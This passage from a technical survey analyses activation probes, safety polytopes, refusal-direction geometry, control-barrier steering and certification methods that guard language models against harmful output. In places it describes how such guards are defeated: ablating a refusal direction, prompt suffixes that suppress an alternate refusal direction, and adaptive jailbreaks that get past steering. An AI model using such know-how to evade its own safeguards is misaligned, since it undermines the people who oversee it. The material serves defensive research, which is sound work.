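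The head is also the easiest part of the guard to understand. It flags exactly the vectors for which w · x + b exceeds ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which means every vector on one side of a flat boundary. Predicting where the large network will place an untried harmful prompt is the hard part, and a proof about the head can't establish that. Retraining the network also moves the activations, so the auditor would have to redraw the region.

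Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use the same kind of activation but do not attempt a proof, arguing that nobody can formally verify a policy written in natural language. They estimate the probability that each of a guard's verdicts is wrong under the written policy, using one linear probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. They reverse the verdicts that are probably wrong.

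In tests on three guards and two datasets, this method caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe content that the guards had missed. A language model applied the policy to supply the correct answers. The change in the share of harmless content blocked ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 percentage points. The guards' last layers therefore contained information about harm that their own heads had not used.

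## Probes, polytopes and cones learned from labelled activations

Instead of drawing a region around harmful activations alone, researchers can learn its boundary from harmful and harmless examples together. The simplest way to do so is with a linear probe. They run labelled texts through a language model, record an activation h for each one, and fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that w · h + b is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. The unsafe region is then

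{h : w · h + b > t},

where t is the threshold. This is a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary, like the region that a guard's head flags. But a probe has to work with the activations of a model that developers trained to write text, not to sort prompts.

### Concepts as directions

The case for a flat boundary rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

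h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

Suppose "chemistry" contributes (3, 0) to an activation and "intent to harm" contributes (0, 2). A harmless chemistry question lies at (3, 0) and a harmful one at (3, 2). A probe with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 1 detects intent regardless of topic. If "chemistry" instead contributes (3, 1.5), the same probe flags every chemistry question, and the boundary has to tilt to correct for the overlap. A model with more concepts than dimensions can't make all the concepts' directions perpendicular, so some will overlap.

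*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak hypothesis, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions to the strong version. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use a spiral for the numbers they add. The weak version is hard to refute because finding one concept that isn't a direction doesn't show that others aren't.

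How well a probe works can also depend on how people describe the concept. Lee and colleagues review an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. "Harmful" is also a label that people chose, and a model may divide texts differently.

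### How much probes catch

Probes do well on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful examples caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 99% on the part of WildJailbreak that leaves out the jailbreaks, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the model's activations hold safety information in linearly separable form, but their probes are six-layer networks with 12.6 million parameters, so the results can't show that a linear boundary would be enough.

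McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) set probes a harder test in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes to detect *high-stakes* conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. This category is broader than harmful requests and includes requests for medical advice. They used training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them written by people.

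The average AUROC across those datasets was above 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. The probes matched medium-sized language models used as monitors, with around a millionth of the compute. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%.

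Real traffic would probably be harder still, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from the test sets as well as the training set. GPT-4o also labelled both, so the probes may have learned to reproduce how it applies the label "high-stakes". The researchers checked samples by hand, however, and found substantial agreement with its labels.

A probe scores the activation at every token, so classifying a whole text requires a rule for combining the scores. If the guard averages them, the unsafe region is a half-space for the average activation. If it takes the highest score, one token is enough to make the whole text unsafe. The best probe in development tests learned how much weight to give each token, so its unsafe region over whole texts is not a half-space. It classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes, but not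 after the researchers deleted "emergency".

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in probes for biological and chemical weapons. A probe with an AUROC of 97.4% still raised false alarms when harmless expert discussions used a few sensitive terms. The researchers trained a probe to average its scores on the eight highest-scoring stretches of 16 tokens, so that a single term could not determine the result. This raised the detection rate for harmful exchanges by about 36% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

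### A safe set with many facets

A half-space that contains two points also contains every point on the line segment between them, and more training data can't remove this limitation. Suppose that a harmful request about weapons has the features (3, 0.6) and a harmful request for someone's private data has (0.6, 3). Suppose also that a harmless question about gun-licence records, which touches on both topics, has (1.8, 1.8). This point is halfway between the other two, so any half-space that contains both harmful requests also contains the harmless question.

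Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use several flat boundaries at once. Their *Safety Polytope* is the set of feature vectors f that satisfy

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Each *facet* k has a direction φₖ and a threshold ξₖ. A text is safe if it is on the right side of every facet and unsafe otherwise. The example needs only two facets, which require the first and second features to each be at most 2. The licence question satisfies both conditions, and each harmful request violates one.

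The facets come from examples that carry only the label "safe" or "unsafe". With a margin κ, the training loss for a safe example is

Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ),

which is zero only if the example lies inside every facet with room to spare. For an unsafe example it is

max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z),

where z is the one facet assigned to that example. This is normally the facet it violates most. To stop a few facets from taking all the examples, the algorithm moves some at random to other facets that they also violate.

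With κ = 0.5, the weapons request has a loss of max(0, 0.5 − 3 + 2) = 0. The licence question has a loss of 0.3 for each facet because it lies only 0.2 inside each one. A new harmful request at (1, 1.5) would wrongly fall inside the safe set. Its nearest facet is the second, which gives a loss of 0.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 1. The second facet's threshold would have to be below 1.5 to exclude this request but above 1.8 to include the licence question, so training has to tilt the facet or change the features.

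The features come from a learned *concept encoder*, which multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives 16,384 features, and an extra penalty keeps most of them at or near zero. Because the encoder is nonlinear, the safe set is a polytope only in feature space. In activation space, its boundary can bend and the set can split into separate pieces. If the activation has one coordinate h, the features max(0, h) and max(0, −h) allow a single facet to forbid everything between −1 and 1 and permit everything on either side.

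Chen and colleagues take the shape from planning problems in which an agent must keep its expected costs below set limits. In those problems, a mixture of safe strategies is also safe, so the safe set is convex. That result is about long-run averages, so it is no reason to expect a point midway between two harmless activations to be harmless.

### Moving an activation back inside

When an activation h₀ falls outside the safe set, the method looks for the nearest activation inside it, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. If we ignore the encoder, the weapons request at (3, 0.6) moves to (2, 0.6). The model computes its next token from the edited activation, and the method repeats the check at every token.

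In practice, Chen and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty for being outside the safe set, then take 100 small steps to reduce the sum of the distance moved and the penalty. In the example, moving one unit adds 1 to this sum. If the penalty is 4 per unit outside, moving to the boundary lowers the sum. If it is 0.5, the sum is lowest when the activation stays at (3, 0.6). The edit therefore has no certificate and can leave an activation outside the safe set.

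The researchers trained polytopes on replies to the three most effective attacks on each model and tested them against nine attacks. They compared the polytope with an ordinary neural classifier of equal size, which they also used for steering.

| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Classification accuracy, ordinary network | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |
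| Attacks that succeed, no defence | 12.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% |
| Attacks that succeed, polytope steering | 0.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Attacks that succeed, ordinary network steering | 5.1% | 40.5% | 16.4% |

The ordinary network was more accurate on all three models, but the polytope was much better for steering. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the polytope's geometry. Another possible reason is that a facet's violation grows steadily with distance from the boundary, which gives a constant push back towards it, whereas an ordinary classifier's output flattens out once it is confident. A region can therefore be useful for changing a model's behaviour even if it isn't the best available description of harm.

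The averages also obscure large differences between attacks. On Qwen2, steering reduced the success rates of eight of the nine attacks to below 2%, but the ninth, which adapts to the model, succeeded every time. Against many attacks, steering made the models produce incoherent text, especially Ministral. This counts as a successful defence, but incoherent text would be of little use to someone whose harmless request triggered the steering.

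Steering hardly changed scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions. But when the researchers used the same polytope to reject text, replacing each flagged token with "Sorry", Ministral's score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The unsafe region must have included activations from many ordinary exam answers. The problem didn't show under steering because the edits did little damage to those answers.

The paper includes a theorem about how many examples it takes to learn a polytope to a given accuracy. The theorem assumes that some polytope separates the safe and unsafe examples perfectly. But on BeaverTails, which has about 330,000 labelled examples in 14 categories of harm, the learned polytopes classified only 80–82% correctly when trained on all the data together. The theorem also covers only new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples.

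### Two planes and a cone

Chen and colleagues needed 20 to 30 facets for the best defence, and many of these rarely had any effect. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller description. They trained a separate set of planes for each BeaverTails category and replaced the concept encoder with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that turns an activation into a long list of features, few of them active at once, and can reconstruct the activation from that list.

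With these features, two planes were the best choice for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. One category needed three, and the researchers have no result for sexual content. Accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%. Uehara and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that the boundary of each kind of harm has a simple linear description.

The choice of two planes is somewhat doubtful because the method could not have shown that one was enough. They grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and kept the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are. That score is undefined for a single cluster, and their other searches also began at two. The autoencoder may not explain the high accuracy. In a separate comparison of layers, two planes with random starting directions averaged 97.2% on the same layer of the same model, compared with 97.0% for the results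 with the autoencoder.

They also tried replacing each flat facet with a cone. A cone has a tip a, an axis φ of length 1 and an angle α, and a feature vector f is unsafe if

(f − a) · φ − ‖f − a‖ cos α > 0,

which means that the line from the tip to f makes an angle of less than α with the axis. Take a cone with its tip at (2, 0), an axis pointing along the first coordinate and an angle of 45°. The point (4, 1) gives 2 − 2.24 × 0.71 = 0.42, so it is unsafe. The point (3, 2) gives 1 − 1.58 = −0.58, so it is safe, although a flat facet at 2 would forbid both. At 90° the cosine is zero and the cone becomes a half-space.

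In a single model covering all the categories, cones classified 95.6% of examples correctly and flat facets 94.0%. This gap may come from scaling rather than shape. The researchers scaled the cones' directions to length 1 but left the facets' directions at lengths between 4.9 and 17.3, and they attribute the facets' lower score to this. Cylinders, whose directions they also scaled, reached 95.0% even though 27 of 36 had shrunk to a radius of zero and were acting as pairs of flat boundaries.

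All these accuracy figures come from BeaverTails examples like those used in training, and Uehara and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They tested a polytope on a separate set of 482 prompts with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of harmless prompts answered from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Why false claims are hard to enclose

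Misinformation is among the hardest categories. It had the lowest accuracy of the 14 categories on each of Chen's three models, between 71.5% and 75.5%. With one facet, accuracy was 50% to 56%, about the same as guessing. In the follow-up, misinformation scored 69.4% on the small model and 94.9% on the larger one, where it was still the lowest.

A threat usually shows in the wording, but a false claim can be worded almost the same as a true one. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" differs from the true sentence by one name. A region of activation space can separate the two only if the model has learned the fact and represents it in a way that the boundary can use. Researchers have found directions for truthfulness in some models. But Lee and colleagues also report that Merullo and colleagues tested two models and found a linear representation of the relation between countries and capitals,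 but none for companies and their chief executives. Company and executive names seldom appear together in the training data. A probe might therefore catch false claims about well-known facts but miss those about obscure facts, which readers are also least able to notice.

Facts also change. If a company replaces its chief executive, a sentence naming the old one becomes false. A model with fixed weights still computes the same activation for the same text, so the sentence stays on the same side of every facet until someone retrains the model or moves the boundary.

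The 94.9% might mean that larger models encode enough factual information to identify most false claims in the dataset. It might also mean that BeaverTails contains familiar kinds of misinformation, which a probe can detect by topic or tone. A test with matched pairs of true and false sentences would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Several directions for refusal

When a model reads a dangerous request, it might represent that it is about to refuse, as well as that the request is harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction r from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests, and adding r made it refuse harmless ones. If r has length 1, removing it means replacing each activation x with x − (r · x)r. For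 example, if r is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that one direction is not the whole story. They searched for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

also controls refusal. Such a set is called a cone too, but it is a cone of directions along which to push an activation, whereas the cones of Uehara and colleagues are regions where activations count as unsafe. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

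Perpendicular directions were not independent, since removing one early in the network could weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions where removing one leaves the others unchanged throughout the network, and still found several that affect refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together suppressed refusals more often than removing the original single direction.

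An attack could get past a guard that watches only one refusal direction by working through another. The researchers showed that ordinary text can do this by finding prompt endings that suppressed one of the independent directions, and 36% of the resulting attacks succeeded. A polytope could in principle give each direction its own facet.

Different kinds of refusal also correspond to different directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the two were about 75° apart. Suppressing features linked to the first reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of the other questions at 100%. The test sets had only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the percentages are rough.

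Khindkar and Povarova also cite a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. If so, a model can encode a request as harmful and still answer it. A probe for harmfulness could catch that case. A probe for refusal would miss it, and would also flag harmless questions that the model refuses.

### What a facet means

The labels "safe" and "unsafe" don't determine which of these a facet will learn. In the attack experiments, every prompt came from an attack, and the label recorded whether the model's reply was unsafe. Many of the "safe" examples were presumably refusals. A facet trained on them could separate answering from refusing, whatever the answer contains. This would explain why rejecting flagged text lowered Ministral's exam scores so much, since such a facet would flag exam answers too. The researchers also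 gave every token in a reply the label of the whole reply, so the word "the" in a harmful text counted as an unsafe example.

The labels also don't determine which unsafe examples each facet catches. The loss only requires each unsafe example to be past at least one facet, no matter which. In the earlier example, one facet caught weapons and the other private data, but the features could have been arranged so that one caught long requests and the other short ones, possibly with the same loss. With few examples, the labels hardly constrain the boundary either. Khindkar and Povarova fitted their directions to 10 prompts per category in 3,584 dimensions, and they note that a linear classifier can then separate any two groups perfectly.

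Chen and colleagues found that facets specialise to some extent without category labels. They measured how much information each facet's violations gave about each category of harm, and strong links were more often confined to one facet with the concept encoder than without it. However, they divided each category's scores by the highest score for that category, so every category has at least one facet that scores 1, even if no facet gives much information about it.

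For more direct evidence, they hid individual words in texts about child abuse and measured how much each facet's output changed. One facet reacted mainly to words about kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. This connects facets to vocabulary, which also misled the probes for high-stakes conversations and biological weapons. Someone could check whether the "kidnapping" facet represents more than the word by testing it on descriptions of kidnappings that avoid the usual terms, and on harmless texts that use them.

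## Keeping generation inside a learned safe set

When an activation falls outside the Safety Polytope, the method edits it to reduce a penalty but doesn't guarantee where it ends up. Control engineers have a stricter method, which keeps a moving system, such as a car, away from an obstacle by limiting how fast it may approach. Several groups have applied this idea to language models and proved theorems about the result.

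### How a barrier works

A *control barrier function* b gives each state of a system a number, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For a car driving towards a wall, b could be the remaining distance. The rule is that b may fall by at most a fraction α of its current value in each step:

b(next) − b(now) ≥ −α b(now), with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose the state is a single number h, with b(h) = h and α = 0.5. The system is at 0.4 and about to move by −0.6, which would take it to −0.2, outside the safe set. The rule allows a fall of at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A *safety filter* replaces the planned move with the nearest permitted move, −0.2, so the system lands at 0.2. The next step can take it no lower than 0.1, and the one after that no lower than 0.05.

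After n steps, b is at least (1 − α)ⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the rule therefore stays there, a property called *forward invariance*. In continuous time, the rule is db/dt ≥ −αb for some positive α, and b is then at least b(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

The rule also pushes a system that is already outside the safe set back toward it. If b is −0.2, it must rise by at least 0.1 in the next step, to −0.1 or higher, and then to at least −0.05. The violation at least halves with each step but may never reach zero.

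For the proof to work, every state must have at least one permitted action, and the engineer must know how each action changes the state. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that check a model's commands before a machine carries them out. In these systems, the physics of the machine determines what each command will do. When the output is text, researchers have to decide what counts as the state and how it changes.

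### Filtering tokens

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and uses a classifier's score for the text as b. For each likely next token, its filter appends the token, scores the new text and sets the token's probability to zero if the score breaks the rule. It then scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the filter blocks the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

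The filter was tested on Llama 3, with a sentiment classifier used to keep the text positive. One test began with "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". With α = 1, the filter blocks only tokens that would immediately make the text non-positive, and it blocked about 210 tokens per continuation. The stricter setting, α = 0.8, blocked only 138, probably because the text stayed farther from the boundary.

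That advantage became much less clear in a follow-up with 50 other openings. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, report 368 blocked tokens with α = 1 and between 299 and 575 with intermediate values. With α = 0, which does not allow the score to fall, the filter blocked about 10,500 tokens per continuation, and one text ended in a string of hashtags.

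The guarantee is unusually direct because the filter scores the actual next text. A text that starts in the classifier's safe set stays there as long as a permitted token exists at every step. But the classifier learned from whole texts, so it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". The filter may also block "You are clumsy" before the model can add "but you have high aspirations!" To reduce this problem, Miyaoka and Inoue tried generating three tokens at a time and checking only the result. The later method *RBCBF* can return to an earlier point in the text and correct the probabilities there. *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, by Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka, uses the filter to keep a chatbot on its subject.

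### Correcting activations with BarrierSteer

Scoring every candidate token with a second model takes time. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the barrier inside the language model. Its method, BarrierSteer, checks one activation per token and edits it if necessary.

The training data for the barriers came from running nine kinds of attack with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A classifier labeled each reply safe or unsafe, and every token's activation at layer 20 received the label of the whole reply, as in the polytope's training. For Gemma-2-9B, this produced about 2.1 million safe activations and 0.7 million unsafe ones.

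Tran and colleagues defend this copying by arguing that an activation carries information about the prompt and the reply so far, as well as the current word. But the barriers may partly learn to separate answering from refusing, as the polytope's facets may have done.

Each of the four barriers b₁, …, b₄ is a small neural network that turns an activation h into one number. The training loss is

Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(h)) for a safe activation, and

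max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε) for an unsafe one.

As with the polytope's facets, a safe activation must satisfy every barrier, and an unsafe one must violate at least one by a margin ε. These boundaries can curve, unlike the flat facets.

During generation, BarrierSteer leaves the current activation hₜ alone if no barrier is negative. Otherwise it treats the change since the previous token, v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as a movement and looks for the closest movement u that obeys the barrier rule:

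minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇bₖ(hₜ) · u + αbₖ(hₜ) ≥ 0 for every k.

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem of minimising a squared quantity under linear constraints. The gradient ∇bₖ points in the direction that increases bₖ fastest, so ∇bₖ · u estimates how much the movement u changes bₖ. The edited activation is hₜ₋₁ + u.

With a single barrier, the program has an exact solution:

u = v + max(0, −(∇b · v + αb) / ‖∇b‖²) ∇b.

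The formula adds just enough of the gradient to satisfy the constraint, so the computer needs no search.

This update differs from the textbook rule because it evaluates the barrier at hₜ but starts the step from hₜ₋₁. In the earlier example, hₜ₋₁ is 0.4 and hₜ is −0.2. With α = 0.5, the constraint becomes u ≥ 0.1, so the activation lands at 0.5 instead of the textbook rule's 0.2. If the boundary is flat and the previous activation was inside, the edited one will be inside too. This isn't guaranteed when the boundary is curved, because the gradient at one point may not be accurate over the whole step. The edited activation can also stay outside if the previous one was outside.

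### Merging several barriers

To use the exact solution with several barriers, Tran and colleagues combine them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κbₖ(h)).

B is always below the lowest of the bₖ, so if B is at least zero, every barrier is satisfied. A larger κ makes the gap smaller. If two barriers have values of 0.5 and 0.1, B is almost exactly 0.1 when κ = 100. When κ = 1, B is about −0.41, which counts as a violation even though both barriers are satisfied. With K barriers, the gap is at most (ln K)/κ. The main tests use four barriers and κ = 100, so the gap is at most 0.014.

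The choice of κ matters much more in another experiment, which combined 14 barriers, each trained on one category of harm from the WildGuardMix dataset. The unmodified Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful replies to 22.8% of prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together to 0.9%. Each single barrier was tested on all 14 categories, so it must have learned something much broader than its own category.

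Tran and colleagues set κ to 0.01 and say that a small value takes more of the barriers into account. This κ also puts B at least (ln 14)/0.01 ≈ 264 below the barriers' average. Unless the barriers' values are in the hundreds, the rule requires a very large correction every time the filter acts. They also set the steering strength α to 1, and at that strength the HarmBench barriers made the same model refuse 77% of harmless prompts in XSTest. There are no usefulness scores for the merged WildGuardMix barriers, so the 0.9% could partly reflect needless refusals or damaged text.

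### Safety, usefulness and speed

For the main tests, Tran and colleagues used 80 HarmBench requests held out of training. The "known attacks" in the table are the nine kinds used in training. The adaptive attack is new and searches for prompts that work while the defence is running. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
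| Known attacks that succeed, no defence | 19.5% | 51.2% | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| Known attacks that succeed, polytope | 8.0% | 23.9% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Known attacks that succeed, BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Adaptive attack succeeds, no defence | 70.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive attack succeeds, BarrierSteer | 53.0% | 19.6% | 1.6% | 24.8% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused, no defence | 28.0% | 20.4% | 41.6% | 27.6% |
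| Harmless XSTest prompts refused, BarrierSteer | 32.0% | 21.0% | 43.4% | 29.4% |
| GSM8K problems solved, no defence | 74.2% | 64.2% | 20.9% | 24.9% |
| GSM8K problems solved, BarrierSteer | 73.7% | 62.6% | 20.9% | 13.0% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the known attacks on every model. Against the adaptive attack, its results ranged from excellent on Llama2 to poor on Gemma. MMLU scores hardly changed, but Qwen2 solved only about half as many math problems as before. Polytope steering had the same problem, with 12.6%.

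The stated strength for these tests is α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 match the paper's separate results for α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack on Gemma succeeded 73% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. At 0.1, Qwen2 refused 60% of harmless XSTest prompts instead of 29%. An operator would therefore have to tune the strength for each model, and would need separate test data to do it fairly.

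On Qwen2, BarrierSteer makes a correction in 2.4 milliseconds, while the polytope method's 100 small steps take 191. Generating a full set of replies took 35 seconds with no defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with the polytope method.

### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A barrier rule lets a system get arbitrarily close to the boundary, so a small error can push it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin that the system may not enter.

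The filter builds on a mathematical model from *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) that treats a language model's depth as time, so the tokens' vectors flow continuously through the network instead of jumping from layer to layer. The filter pushes only on the first token's vector, while a toxicity classifier scores the last token's vector. The push reaches the last token through attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another, much as a car's accelerator changes its position only through its speed. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), the key result is that a toxicity classifier qualifies as a barrier for almost every choice of the model's weights.

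Let b be the toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score, let ε be the margin and let c be a larger target distance. Singh and colleagues define a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without limit as b falls towards ε. One version is

V(b) = ln(b / (b − ε)).

The filter chooses the smallest push that ensures

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(b) − V(c)),

where β sets the speed of recovery. Whenever b is below c, V is above V(c) and has to fall, which moves b back towards c. V can therefore never exceed both its starting value and V(c). Reaching the margin would require V to be infinite, so b never gets there. The theorem states that

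b(t) ≥ min(b(0), c) > ε.

In the tests, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.3. A system that starts at 0.2 never drops below 0.2 and recovers towards 0.3. One that starts at 0.4 may drop to 0.3 but no lower.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The system must start outside the margin and not be approaching it too quickly. The classifier must be smooth, with a gradient that never vanishes, and the first token must be able to move the last token's vector in every direction. The filter must update its push continuously and be free to push as hard as necessary. If the system reaches a state where the classifier's gradient vanishes or the first token loses its influence, the guarantee no longer holds.

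The result about "almost every choice of weights" means that unsuitable weights are vanishingly rare for any one state, but different states can rule out different weights. Someone would therefore still have to check the trained model's actual weights across the whole region where the guarantee is supposed to hold.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a model with one attention head and two tokens, each a point on a circle. They defined toxicity as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier, but the average push was about 56 times as strong. Even so, 1.3% of the trials entered the margin, probably because the program updates its push at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. The researchers make no claim about the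 safety of practical language models, and a two-token model can't show what such strong pushes would do to the text.

### What each guarantee assumes

| | Miyaoka and Inoue | Tran and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the barrier | Classifier captures the intended harm, even in unfinished text | Learned barriers capture the intended harm | Toxicity classifier captures the intended harm |
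| Smoothness | None | Barriers have continuous gradients | Classifier is twice differentiable |
| How the state moves | Exactly known: the text gains a token | Activation moves as the filter directs, over one short step | Vectors flow continuously through the layers |
| Available actions | A permitted token always exists | Corrections of any size | Continuous pushes of any size |

Smoothness is the easiest of these to achieve. Tran and colleagues build their barriers from smooth functions. If a classifier has sharp corners, Singh and colleagues suggest running the filter on a smooth approximation of it. If the approximation's score is always within 0.03 of the original's, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original.

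No theorem here can establish that the barrier captures the intended harm, because keeping generation inside a set is a separate problem from choosing the right set. A wider margin doesn't solve this either, because a classifier can give a dangerous text a very low toxicity score, which places the text deep inside the safe set, far from any margin.

### Does one correction control the next activation?

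Forward invariance depends on each state following from the last. A car's next position depends on where the filter left it, but a language model's next activation depends much less closely on the previous one.

BarrierSteer edits the activation at layer 20. The remaining layers turn the edited activation into probabilities, and the model picks a token. It then processes this new token from the first layer upwards. On the way to layer 20, it uses information about earlier tokens only from layers below the edit. The edit can therefore affect the next activation at layer 20 only by changing which token the model picks. If the model picks the same token as it would have without the edit, the next activation at layer 20 is the same too. (The edit does affect the later layers, so it can still influence what the model writes afterwards.)

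In the one-dimensional example, the filter can hold the state at 0.2, but the next token's activation might still be −0.7, and the filter would then have to correct that too. The theorem doesn't limit how far outside the safe set each new activation may fall. Filtering whole texts avoids this problem because a text changes only by the token that the filter permits.

Tran and colleagues reply that they use the difference between two activations only to choose a correction for the current token, and that BarrierSteer checks the barriers again at every token. They acknowledge that the method gives no worst-case guarantee, because their data cannot cover every possible generation and later layers can still turn a "safe" activation into unsafe text. They also say that an edited activation may remain outside the safe set. They treat the guarantees as conditional on the barriers being correct, and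 base their case for the method on the measured fall in successful attacks.

This reply is reasonable, because the theorem could hardly explain the results anyway. Under the theorem, an activation outside the safe set has its violation shrunk by a factor of e^(−α), a reduction of only 1% when α = 0.01 and about 10% when α = 0.1. A likelier explanation is that the edit starts from the previous token's activation and so undoes the latest movement towards harm. The direction of the correction matters too. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed edit, 12.5% or 18.2% of the known attacks still succeeded, depending on the edit, compared with none under BarrierSteer.

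The same classifier labelled the training replies and evaluated the test replies, so the reported success rates don't account for any harm it fails to detect.

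## Upper bounds on the probability of forbidden outputs

Several groups of researchers have tried to directly bound the probability that a language model writes something forbidden, which none of the barrier theorems does. In this approach, the unsafe region is a set of texts, and the certificate is an upper bound on the probability that the model produces a text in that set.

### Starting from what is permitted

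Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, begin with the subjects a system is supposed to discuss. Their example is a health service's chatbot, which should answer only medical questions, even if a user adds a string of symbols designed to make it explain tax fraud.

The forbidden set F contains only some of the texts outside this permitted domain. The operator chooses them by asking whether an attacker would want the text and whether it could hurt anyone. Instructions for tax fraud belong in F, but "The sky is blue" repeated three times does not, even though it isn't medical. A love poem might belong in F, because people who use the chatbot to write free poetry add to its running costs.

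Let M(y | x) be the probability that the system answers prompt x with exactly the text y. An *atomic certificate* for y is a number ε_y such that

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A guarantee for every prompt also covers jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. It is much wider than the masking certificates for guards, which covered only a few changed tokens in one known prompt.

A *domain certificate* uses a single number ε for the whole forbidden set:

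M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every text y in F.

This still limits only the probability of each individual forbidden text, so the total probability that the system writes a forbidden text can be far higher.

### The guide model and the rejection rule

The algorithm, called VALID, uses two models. The main model L is large and capable and writes the answers. The *guide* G is a small language model trained only on permitted text. It never receives the user's prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it. It is used only to compute G(y), the probability that it would have written the main model's answer y.

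1. The main model writes an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The system accepts y if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the operator chooses.
3. If the system rejects y, the main model tries again, up to T attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, the system replies "Abstained".

With k = 2, the main model's probability for each token may be, on average, up to 2² = 4 times the guide's. Suppose the main model gives every token in two answers a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the first answer, which is medical, and 0.01 in the second, which is about tax fraud. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the system accepts the first answer and rejects the second.

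The theorem is that, for every prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

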